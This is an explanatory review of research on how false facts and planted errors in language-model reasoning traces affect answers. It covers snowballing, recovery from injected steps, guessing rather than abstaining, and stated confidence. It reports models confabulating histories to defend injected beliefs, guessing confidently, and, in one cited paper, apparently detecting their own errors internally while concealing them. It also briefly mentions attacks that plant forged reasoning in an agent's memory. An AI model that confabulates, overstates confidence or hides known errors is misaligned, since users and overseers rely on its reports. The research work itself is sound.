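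The rest of the improvement depends on what the trace contains. For simple questions, traces mostly list possible answers, related facts and plans for searches that the model can't carry out. They rarely include logical derivations. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts, removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of a similar length, which they call factual priming. In one example, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning. When given the related facts from its own trace, which included the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra.

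Factual priming is risky because false facts about a subject may lead the model away from the right answer, just as true ones can lead it towards that answer.

### Do false facts in a trace cause false answers?

Gekhman and colleagues generated 100 reasoning traces for each question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, with web search, check every fact separately. They called a trace clean if all its facts were true. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces that contained at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

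Question difficulty could explain this gap even if the false facts had no effect. A model that knows little about an obscure painter will probably get both the background and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten clean traces and at least ten with false facts. They plotted the accuracy of the traces with false facts against that of the clean traces. If false facts made no difference, the fitted line would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

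Question difficulty therefore seems to explain much of the original gap. Before this adjustment, traces with false facts were 64% as accurate as clean ones on SimpleQA-Verified and 45% as accurate on EntityQuestions. The slopes suggest ratios closer to 84% and 86%, if the fitted lines pass near zero. Even these figures may exaggerate the effect, because some of the clean-trace accuracies were calculated from as few as ten traces, and random error in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real difference.

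Traces of the same question can also differ in more than their facts. A trace that begins by confusing two people with the same name will probably contain false facts and end in a false answer, but the early confusion would cause both. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the audit in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 works. The audit observed facts rather than inserting them, so difficulty, confidence or something else about the trace could explain the result. The only direct evidence they found that models reuse errors came from an attack that put forged reasoning into an agent's memory.

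False facts in a model's reasoning probably still have some causal effect on its answers. The extracted facts clearly changed the model's answers in the priming experiment, and there is no obvious reason why only true facts would do so. But the effect may be modest. In a simulation, Gekhman and colleagues first kept only traces that mentioned facts, which raised accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Also requiring all the facts to be true raised accuracy to 31.3% and 59.8%, further gains of only 1.1 and 1.4 points. Planting a false statement in a trace and comparing the result with the original would measure the effect directly.

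A model also catches many of its own false claims while reasoning. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked a model about the technical documents that define internet protocols and selected questions that it consistently answered falsely. When the question itself was accurate, the average reasoning trace contained 53 claims, about seven of them false. The model adopted 46% of its own false claims, corrected 42% and rejected 13%. The share adopted is probably lower in general, because these traces all ended in false answers.

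Other questions contained false statements. Here, the model adopted 56% of the false facts it had produced itself but only 26% of those in the question. This suggests that the model scrutinises its recalled facts less carefully than a user's claims.

Lu and colleagues also edited corrections into the failed traces. The model accepted 72% of all their edits, but they reversed the false outcome in only 22.5% of cases. As Yu and colleagues point out, these two rates don't give the chance that the model recovers once it has accepted a correction. In one example, the model accepted the correction and dropped a false claim that depended on the original error, but another false claim survived and the answer was still wrong. A typical failed trace contained about seven false claims, so it isn't surprising that fixing one was often not enough.

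### Bias, risk and runs of false claims

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied how one false claim follows another in long answers, such as biographies. It tested 11 open models with reasoning switched off, so the results apply to reasoning traces only by analogy. Claude checked the claims, mostly by searching the web, and any it found unsupported counted as false.

The analysis compares each model with a stronger one, word by word (strictly, token by token). For each word x that could come next, their disagreement is

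δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x),

where p_M is the model's probability for the word and p_O is the stronger model's. Averaging over the words the model might choose, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ].

The first part is the square of the bias, where the bias is the average disagreement. The second is the risk, which measures how much the disagreement varies across possible words.

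For example, suppose the weaker model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, while the stronger model gives them 99% and 1%. The two models mostly agree, so the squared bias is only 0.02. But one time in ten, the weaker model will write a word to which it gives ten times the probability that the stronger model does, and the risk is 0.52. If the stronger model had also given 90% and 10%, the risk would be zero. The weaker model's uncertainty is the same in both cases, so it can't show how large the risk is on its own.

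Both parts shrank from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-14B, but risk grew from 31% to 49% of the total. At the first false claim in an answer, the model's uncertainty and the risk jumped together. The rise in uncertainty then halved in less than one token, while the rise in risk took about three to five tokens to halve. Chakrabarti interprets this as risk turning into bias. Once the model has chosen a doubtful word, it can no longer choose a better one, and it can be quite certain about how to continue a sentence that is already wrong. But three to five tokens is only a few words, so this lingering risk can't by itself explain errors several sentences later.

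False claims tended to follow other false claims. The table shows how often a claim was false, depending on whether the previous claim was true or false. It covers only answers that contained both true and false claims, which partly controls for how well the model knew the topic.

| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Reported ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
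| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

From 1.7B upwards, the difference between the error rates after a false claim and after a true one hardly changes with model size, staying at about 20 points. The ratio of the two rates keeps rising because larger models make fewer errors after a true claim. Chakrabarti takes the ratio's steady rise with size as evidence that larger models snowball more, but larger models also made fewer errors after a false claim.

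False claims can occur in a row without one causing the next. Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure subject, and the checker can split a single false sentence into several false claims.

Chakrabarti therefore tried an intervention. A stronger model ran alongside the weaker one, and the method stepped in whenever the stronger model favoured a word that the weaker one had greatly underrated. For a couple of tokens, it replaced the weaker model's probabilities with

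q(x) ∝ p_M(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x)).

Here μ is the average disagreement. A larger λ makes words with unusual disagreement less likely, and ν is set to keep the average at μ, so the method reduces the risk without changing the bias.

Across six models, this removed 35 to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. In Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims fell from 35% to 13%. Increasing the spread of disagreement did not help in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so the improvement probably didn't come just from disturbing the text. These figures are a best case, because Chakrabarti picked the most successful setting for each model afterwards. Most of the samples were also small, and the method needs a stronger model at every step.

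The method also leaves the first false claim in place and intervenes wherever the two models diverge sharply. It shows that better word choices prevent many later errors, but it can't show how many of those errors the first false claim would have caused.

A second version came closer to testing this by intervening only between two consecutive false claims. It prevented 21 to 60% of the second false claims. But the pairs were selected because the second claim was false, so generating the passage again without intervening would also have removed some of the errors. Judging from the table, a fresh attempt by Qwen3-8B would produce a true second claim about half the time, while the intervention did so only 33 to 39% of the time. The experiment needs a comparison with ordinary second attempts before it can support a causal conclusion.

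### Are larger models less reliable?

Chakrabarti opens by stating that bigger language models are less reliable. The main evidence is relative growth, which is the increase in the rate of false claims from the start of an answer to the end, divided by the starting rate. On FActScore, a standard test, 13.8% of the claims at the start of Qwen3-32B's biographies are false. Relative growth of 230% raises that rate to 13.8% × (1 + 2.3), or about 45%, by the end.

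The next table does this calculation for all the Qwen3 models on FActScore and on LongFact++, which covers a wider range of topics.

| Model | FActScore: start | Growth | End | LongFact++: start | Growth | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 97% | 2% | 99% | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7B | 90% | 6% | 95% | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| 4B | 67% | 39% | 92% | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8B | 42% | 63% | 69% | 21% | 97% | 42% |
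| 14B | 16% | 127% | 36% | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32B | 14% | 230% | 45% | 11% | 153% | 28% |

In absolute terms, larger models mostly finish with fewer errors. On FActScore, the growth in the 32B model's error rate is more than three times that of the 8B model, but its biographies end about 45% false, compared with 69% for the 8B model. The smallest model's error rate hardly grows because it starts at 97% and can't grow by more than about 3%.

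Two results give reason to doubt that size always helps, though they don't support the headline. The 14B model finishes ahead of the 32B model on FActScore, but the uncertainty is large (the interval for growth alone puts the 32B model's final rate anywhere from 34% to 56%). On WildHallucinations, which asks about subjects from real chatbot conversations, the 8B and 32B models finish at about 87% and 85%.

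In biographies by the 32B model, about one claim in seven is false at the start, but nearly half are false by the end, so checking only the opening is a poor way to judge the whole answer. Snowballing may contribute to this rise in errors, but biographies also tend to begin with the best-known facts and move on to obscure ones, which a model would get wrong more often anyway.

### Why later false claims can be harder to detect

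Semantic entropy is a popular way to detect false claims. The model answers the same prompt many times, and a program groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. If all the answers agree, the entropy is zero. High entropy suggests the model is guessing.

Chakrabarti applied this to individual claims by comparing each one with 25 answers to the same prompt. A small language model judged whether each answer supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and the entropy measured the spread over those three groups. In four Qwen3 models, the average entropy was 28 to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claims. In Qwen3-8B, it was 0.167 for the follow-on claims and 0.255 for the first ones. There were nearly four times as many follow-on claims, so a detector with a fixed threshold would tend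 to miss the larger group.

According to Chakrabarti, the scores fall because the model has committed to a false account and no longer registers much uncertainty. A simpler possible explanation is that the 25 comparison answers start from the original prompt, so they don't contain the first false claim. If an answer invents an album and then gives its release date, most of the other answers won't mention the album. Nearly all of them would therefore neither support nor contradict the date, and the entropy would be close to zero however uncertain the model was. Generating the comparison answers from a point just after the first false claim would help distinguish these explanations. A full test would also need scores for true claims in similar positions, because a detector has to distinguish true claims from false ones.

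Semantic entropy was the best of the seven detection methods that Lu and colleagues tried on their questions about internet protocols, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.71 for the runner-up. But it was slow, taking up to two hours for an input of about 1,000 tokens. In some cases it also gave false traces lower scores than correct ones, because the model kept returning to the same false claim, which made its text more uniform.

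### How a false statement can become a stored fact

A false statement in one reasoning trace can also affect later ones through training. Developers often train reasoning models by having them attempt each question many times and rewarding the attempts that end in a correct answer. This makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including any false facts. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) illustrates this with a trace in which the model places Mount Everest in Arizona, retracts that claim, and then correctly gives Mount Everest as its answer.

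They trained six open models in this way on two sets of factual questions. Roughly 25 to 55% of the sentences in the traces contained a false fact, depending on the model and the questions. The researchers took false facts from successful attempts, made each one an option in a multiple-choice question, and tested versions of the model saved before and after the attempt. On average, the later versions chose the false fact 4.83 percentage points more often. For false facts from questions that were not part of the training, the rise was 0.17 points.

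Retracting a false fact made almost no difference to how much recall of it rose. On the set that allowed a comparison, the increases for retracted and unretracted facts differed by at most 0.18 points in every model. After the training step, the models also chose "None of the above" 7.23 points less often when it was the correct answer. The false facts generally persisted through a second round of training.

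The effect was strongest for the hardest questions. The training method compares each attempt with others at the same question, so a rare success gets a larger reward than a common one. The larger reward probably also reinforces any false facts in that attempt's reasoning more strongly.

A rise of about five points on a multiple-choice test is modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal warn that choosing a false option doesn't mean a model would produce it unprompted. The models also had no training on the comparison questions, so practising a topic might account for some of the difference. False facts from failed attempts at the same questions would make a better control. Still, the results suggest that self-correction can fix the current answer while the retracted fact becomes slightly easier to recall the next time.

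## When a wrong step is planted in the reasoning, does the model follow it?

Researchers directly measure how an error in a reasoning trace affects the answer by inserting one and letting the model continue. How often models follow the error varies widely. One small model followed it in 4% of cases on school maths and about half in the hardest exam subjects. Studies of models trained to reason disagree about whether these models usually recover from planted errors.

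### How the test works

Jia and Mu use only questions that the model has already answered correctly in at least three written steps. They alter one step about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning, remove every step after it, and make the model continue from there.

In one example, a step adds 3 apples to 5 and gets 8. The altered step adds 7 instead of 3 and gets 12. A model that continues with 12 apples has propagated the error. If it continues with 8 without mentioning the error, it has silently bypassed it. If it writes that the problem gave 3 apples, not 7, it has corrected itself.

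Showing the model the whole altered trace and asking for the answer in a new message would be simpler, but the model would be more likely to work the problem out again from the question. The result would then be weaker evidence of how the altered step affects the reasoning that follows it.

Jia and Mu edited the reasoning in seven ways. For maths problems, they changed a number or an operation. For other questions, they confidently asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, added a misleading analogy or negated a factual claim.

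### Errors spread further on harder questions

The experiments used three small open models and three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The table gives each model's normal accuracy, followed by the share of altered traces in which the error propagated.

| Model | GSM8K: accuracy | Propagated | MMLU: accuracy | Propagated | BIG-Bench Hard: accuracy | Propagated |
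|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5% | 3.9% | 74.8% | 22.3% | 57.9% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 12.4% | 40.8% | 62.8% | 40.1% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 38.5% | 5.1% | 52.4% | 2.7% | 20.2% | 16.8% |

In Gemma and Llama, both ordinary chat models, errors spread more on question sets where the model normally scored lower. The maths problems had different edits from the rest, so the fairest comparison is between subjects within MMLU, where the format and edits were the same. Gemma propagated 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where it normally gets 93% of questions right, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it gets 36% right. The highest rate was 53.7%, in the global facts subject, which had only 54 continuations, 29 of which propagated the error.

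Lucky guesses may account for part of this gradient. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. If Gemma knew some of the college mathematics answers and guessed the rest, about three in five of its right answers were guesses, compared with about one in 40 in high-school psychology. Almost any interruption could overturn a guess, whether or not the model built on the planted error. But Jia and Mu found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the planted wording than those that bypassed the error, so the model probably built on at least some of the errors. Inserting a harmless step at the same point would show how many right answers survive an interruption that contains no error.

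Overall, the kind of edit mattered much less than difficulty. In a statistical model of 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%. The kind of edit mattered much more on multistep arithmetic, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where Gemma propagated 18.6% of the verbal edits but 64.5% of the changed numbers. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which involve logic and counting, changed numbers spread slightly less than verbal edits. Changed numbers seem to spread most when the rest of the calculation has to use them. On multistep arithmetic, numbers that were off by one spread about as often as numbers more than double the original.

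Errors planted early in the reasoning propagated 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for those planted late, partly because more steps followed the early errors and could build on them.

Negating a factual claim is the edit that most resembles a wrongly recalled fact. On MMLU, Gemma propagated only 8.5% of negated claims, compared with 31.0% of confidently asserted wrong answers. False premises therefore spread much less often than false conclusions on MMLU, but this pattern did not hold on BIG-Bench Hard, where the rate for negated claims was 32.4%.

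The published labels also need some correction. The two people who labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations agreed with each other 97.4% of the time, but their joint verdict matched the published label only 76% of the time. They judged 86 of the 119 continuations published as self-corrections to be silent bypass, probably because under the automatic labelling instructions, a model counted as correcting itself if it used the right value, even if it never mentioned the error. For negated claims, they reclassified all 31 supposed self-corrections in their sample. In those cases, the model reached the right answer but did not correct the false claim in the trace.

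On BIG-Bench Hard, the human reviewers also found less propagation than the software, which had sometimes misread a right answer as wrong (for example, by taking a stray letter "A" as the model's choice). In a small random sample, they found propagation in 6 of 25 BIG-Bench Hard continuations, compared with 11 in the published labels. They also found it in 4 of 27 continuations from MMLU and none of 8 from GSM8K. The order of the three sets is unchanged, but the samples are too small to show a difference between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU. The spread between MMLU subjects is better evidence for the gradient.

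### Does training for reasoning help?

The third model in the table learned to reason from traces written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It was less accurate than Gemma on all three question sets, but it propagated fewer errors on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard and about as few on GSM8K. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking its own work. The model may instead have copied the right answer from its earlier thinking. It thinks in a separate section before writing a numbered solution, and the edits were in the solution, so it could have copied the answer if the thinking section remained in the input.

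Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the models' thinking sections. They took correct traces from nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, interrupted each trace at five points from 10% to 90% of its length, and had the same model continue it eight times. In one of seven interventions, they inserted an invented mathematical fact. For example, in a problem about placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number, the inserted fact was a false general rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. In other interventions, they added a faulty step, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia.

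The models mostly recovered. For most interventions, they gave at least five right answers out of eight on nearly every problem. Larger models did better, and early interruptions did more damage than late ones, as in Jia and Mu's results.

Recovery often began with a short expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the whole trace so far without changing its content, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions could also more than triple the length of a trace.

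These results probably make recovery look easier than it is. The researchers used only problems that all nine models had solved, including the smallest, so most of the problems must have been easy for the larger ones. Errors should spread least on easy problems, according to the pattern Jia and Mu found.

The same paper includes a cleaner comparison of two versions of Qwen3-30B, one that thinks before answering and one that doesn't. Each had to find the first wrong step in a reasoning trace it hadn't written. On word-sorting problems, the thinking version found it 51% of the time and the other version 3%. The thinking version also scored about 20 points higher on logical deduction and on matching brackets. On arithmetic, both found it about 76% of the time. Training a model to reason therefore seems to help it find errors, but how much it helps varies widely by task.

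### When the reasoning starts in the wrong place

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a much less encouraging conclusion in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They filled the start of a model's thinking section with text from elsewhere and let the model continue. The text could be empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, or a full attempt at the original question that ended in a wrong answer. They tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on maths, science and coding.

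Accuracy fell for every kind of planted text, by as much as 92% of its original level. When asked about the text directly, the models, particularly the larger ones, had been good at recognising most of it as unhelpful. However, they were worse at judging full attempts with wrong answers than at solving the same questions from scratch.

For short irrelevant openings, larger models lost their usual advantage, and the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. To see why, Yang and colleagues read 60 outputs from the 70-billion-parameter model, 30 successes and 30 failures. In 16 of the successes, the model detected that it was working on the wrong question. In 28 of the failures, it continued with the irrelevant topic. The model re-examined its work at least once in 29 of the failures, but it checked only details within the irrelevant reasoning.

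Instructing the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when that text was a full attempt at the question or at an altered version of it. Even then, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy.

Von Recum and colleagues object that this design resembles an attack on the prompt, because none of the planted text comes from the model's own reasoning. That difference probably explains much of the disagreement. In their own experiment, they also inserted the opening of an unrelated line of reasoning, but they placed it after the model's correct work on the question, and models usually recovered. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model had written nothing of its own to return to. A full attempt with a wrong answer also differs from a single false step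 because every later step already supports the error.

A medical study found a similar contrast between large disruptions and single errors, though it measured the quality of the reasoning rather than whether a model follows a planted error. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) damaged chains of clinical reasoning and had a language model score the results for coherence, evidence, invented claims and other qualities. Inserting irrelevant steps, or replacing steps with reasoning about another question, cut the score by 27 to 51%. Multiplying numbers by 2 to 10, or deleting important steps, cut it by only 4 to 7%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning chains are more fragile to reorganisation than to individual factual errors. They also shuffled the order of steps, but the 27 to 51% range doesn't include that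 test.

No model continued from the damaged chains, so the study can't show which errors spread. It shows which errors lower a score that gives the greatest positive weight to coherence. A perfectly coherent argument can include a dose ten times too high, which could harm a patient far more than an irrelevant paragraph would.

### Wrong reasoning followed by a right answer

Sometimes an error spreads through the whole thinking section but does not reach the final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) began a model's thinking with a short passage of reasoning that ended in an arithmetic mistake. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text gave the sum of three and four as six. The model continued from there, calculated that ten eggs were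 left, and finished its thinking with an income of $20. Then, in the answer to the user, it added three and four correctly and gave the right figure, $18.

Jia and Mu tested three DeepSeek-R1 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K problems, the models' thinking ended wrong but their final answer was right in 55%, 77% and 74% of cases, respectively. The models corrected the mistake within the thinking less than 6% of the time. Under Jia and Mu's definitions, a case with wrong thinking and a right final answer is a silent bypass, even though the error spread through every step of the thinking and a person who read only that part would expect the wrong answer.

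Qwen3-4B behaved differently, correcting the planted mistake in its thinking on 43% of the GSM8K problems and 82% of the MATH500 problems, even though MATH500 is harder. Perhaps the model writes longer reasoning for harder problems and so has more opportunities to check its work.

Phan and colleagues argue that the R1 models detect the error internally without mentioning it. They ruled out memorised answers by rewriting the problems with new names and numbers. The R1 models still recovered in 69 to 72% of cases. To test whether a model might ignore its thinking and solve the problem again, they hid the question, leaving only the corrupted thinking. The model still recovered in 41 to 67% of cases. But in their example, a problem about eggs, the thinking still contained the numbers of eggs, so the model could redo the sum without detecting the error.

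The better evidence comes from changing the model's internal activity. The researchers calculated the average difference between activity during answers where the model recovered from a planted error and activity during answers that followed correct thinking. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's activity raised its accuracy on the altered GSM8K problems from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it reduced accuracy to just over 50%. (The model's words were sampled with some randomness in these runs, so the 77% isn't comparable with the earlier figures.) Adding the difference also made the models about 5% better at finding errors in other people's solutions to olympiad problems. Something in the models' activity seems to help them detect errors, although many of the recoveries may still come from redoing the sum.

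### Defending a false belief about the request

A model can recover from an error in its text by checking that text against the question. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, studied what happens when that check fails. Without changing the prompt's text, Ou altered the internal activity of six open reasoning models so that they processed a request for a haiku about one topic as a request about another.

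When asked to repeat the request word for word, the models gave the planted topic in 47 of 48 tests. Of the 96 haikus from the four models that reliably finished their poems, 95 were about the planted topic. Warnings barely helped, and even when the prompt named the true topic again, only 3% of the haikus were about that topic alone.

Some models invented a history to explain the conflict. In one trace, the user had asked for a haiku about a quark, and the planted topic was antibiotics. The model wrote that the user had first asked about a quark and then corrected themselves. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Ou examined most closely, 29% of the traces written after a warning contained a story like this, and the rest asserted the planted topic without explanation. The share rose as the warnings became more explicit, from 8% with a vague warning to 46% with one that named the true topic.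 These percentages are approximate because misreading a warning is hard to distinguish from inventing a story. A person and a language model agreed on 21 of the 24 traces that both classified.

For comparison, Ou put the wrong topic in the prompt as an ordinary request and added the same explicit warning. The model switched to the topic named in the warning in 6 of 8 cases. So the model usually accepted a correction when the wrong topic was in the text, but not when it came from altering the activity the model used to read the text.

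The planted belief in this study was about the user's request, so the results don't directly show how a model defends a false fact about the world. But models responded similarly to false facts implanted by training on thousands of documents, inventing details to defend those too. Training for reasoning may have strengthened the effect in this study, since a small check on a similar model without that training found only a weak effect.

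### Planted errors and a model's own errors

In the experiments that altered only text, the model usually had another way to reach the right answer, by returning to earlier steps, repeating a sum or recalling a fact it knew. Jia and Mu made this especially likely by keeping only questions that Gemma had already answered correctly, 7,691 of 11,390. Leaving aside lucky guesses, their test therefore shows what happens when someone contradicts a fact the model knows, but it can't show what happens when the model has the fact wrong.

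A model's own errors seem to be much harder for it to correct. Phan and colleagues also ran the three R1 models on the original GSM8K problems, without planted errors. When the thinking ended in a wrong result, the final answer was right in only about 7 to 11% of cases, compared with more than half after a planted error. The problems that a model gets wrong without interference are harder for it, which would explain some of the gap. Also, a model would correct a planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 if it redid the sum, but if it has misunderstood the problem, it may well make the same mistake on a second attempt.

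This suggests why both the difficulty of the question and training for reasoning matter. On a hard question, the model has fewer reliable ways to reach the answer without the wrong step. Training for reasoning makes the model more likely to look for another way, but that won't help if every alternative depends on the same false fact.

If someone writes "90 days" into the backup agent's trace but the figure in its weights is 30, the agent may still recall 30 when it schedules the restore, or it may notice the conflict. But if the figure in its weights is 90, restarting the plan will probably produce 90 again, however carefully the agent reasons. The correct figure would then have to come from outside the model, such as from the service's documentation.

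## Do models notice their doubtful premises, and do they say so?

The backup agent will look up the retention period only if something makes it doubt the figure it recalled. That doubt could take three forms. The model's internal activity could differ when the figure is wrong. The model could say its confidence is low. Or it could act on the doubt by checking the documentation or abstaining, which means declining to answer. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an agent can write that it is 60% sure and delete the files anyway, and its internal activity can contain a sign of error that never affects what it writes or does.

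### How often models guess

The simplest thing to measure is the action. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test by a firm that evaluates AI models. It asks difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software, and a model may decline to answer. The firm calls its main measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

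The rate excludes questions that the model answers correctly, so it measures what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer. The table's figures for GPT-6.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The others come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
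|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Each developer defines its own settings, so "max" and "high" don't correspond to fixed amounts of reasoning. Google's Argon ran at "high", which was its top available setting according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

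The rate is a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest, so it got about 5% of all questions wrong. Argon got 48% right and about 2% wrong. Opus 5.5's net score of 48, which is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, implies that it got about 65% right, more than either of the others, and 17% wrong. Of the answers each model gave, about 4% were wrong for Argon, 7% for Carbon and 21% for Opus 5.5.

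Knowing more facts evidently doesn't stop a model from guessing when it doesn't know the answer. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 57%, but its guessing rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

"Guessing" is not quite the right word for some of these errors. A wrong date counts the same in the test whether the model made it up on the spot or retrieved a false date from its weights. In the second case, the model may have had no reason to abstain.

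### What stated confidence predicts

A model that answers when it should abstain might still warn the reader by stating low confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested how informative such statements are. A model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence. Only after that was it shown its answer again and told to choose between showing it to a user and replying "I don't know".

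Kumaran compared the models' stated confidence with the output probability of the chosen answer, measuring both by AUROC. For a signal meant to detect correct answers, AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the AUROC for four models without reasoning traces ranged from 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence and from 0.62 to 0.80 for output probability.

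Stated confidence was better at predicting the model's own later choice. Kumaran calculated the gap

Δ = AUROC for the choice to abstain − AUROC for correctness.

The median gap was 0.13 when models rated their confidence in words and 0.20 when they gave a number, but only 0.02 for the output probabilities. Part of this gap could arise even if stated confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of being right, because if a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, its confidence will predict that choice very well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the output probabilities. What remained still predicted whether the model would abstain, but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Four reasoning models showed the same difference between predicting abstention and predicting correctness.

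So if the backup agent reports 95% confidence in the 90-day figure, that mainly indicates it is about to go ahead. Abstention wouldn't be a much better guide to the figure's accuracy. All four models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points, while their overall abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83%.

Internal confidence does seem to affect what a model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured the average difference in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity between questions it answered confidently and questions it answered hesitantly. Adding this difference to the model's activity on other questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. But the study sorted the questions by the margin between the model's probability for its best answer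 and its probability for the "abstain" option. The difference therefore probably includes some plain inclination to abstain as well as confidence in the answer, which would make the result less surprising.

### Does the model know that it is wrong?

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, make a much stronger claim, that models detect their own reasoning errors and conceal them. They had models solve problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and recorded the internal activity h at the end of each reasoning trace. A probe then estimated the chance that the answer was wrong:

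p(error | h) = σ(w·h + b).

The weights w and the constant b came from 100 solved problems, and σ converts the result into a probability. On 200 new problems, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The model's stated confidence reached only 0.67. On a scale of 1 to 5, it averaged 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones.

The signal also appeared early. The probe scored 0.79 using activity from the first reasoning step alone, while a classifier given only the words of that step scored 0.59. This comparison is weak because it used a sample of only 89, on which the probe scored just 0.80 even with the full trace. The classifier also relied on word frequencies, so a better text classifier might have scored higher.

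The headline AUROC of 0.95 may partly reflect problem difficulty. If a model's activity differs between hard and easy problems, a probe can predict failure without the model having noticed any particular mistake. Yuan and colleagues tested this by generating five traces for each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong traces for the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, wrong traces got error scores 0.55 standard deviations higher, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores follow a bell curve. Much of the 0.95 therefore seems to come from telling hard problems from easy ones. The same conversion gives 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-14B. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, right traces got higher error scores than wrong ones, though only 14 problems had both.

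The 0.95 is also unusual. The other four models that Yuan and colleagues tested on new problems scored between 0.72 and 0.85. Their 0.98 for Qwen2.5-72B comes from repeatedly splitting the 100 training problems. The same method gave 0.92 for the smallest model, which scored only 0.72 on new problems. The 72B model also solved only 33% of its problems, while the much smaller 3B model from the same family solved 53%, which is odd. If many of the 72B model's answers were cut off or in a format that the grader couldn't read, the probe may have been detecting that.

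Attempts to use the signal to correct errors mostly failed. When the researchers generated 12 traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score, Qwen2.5-3B got 62% right. Choosing the most common answer gave 75%, and at least one trace was right for 88% of the problems. Asking the model to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points, and even retrying only the answers known to be wrong raised it by just 1 point. Blending in activity from a correct trace could make the model's output incoherent.

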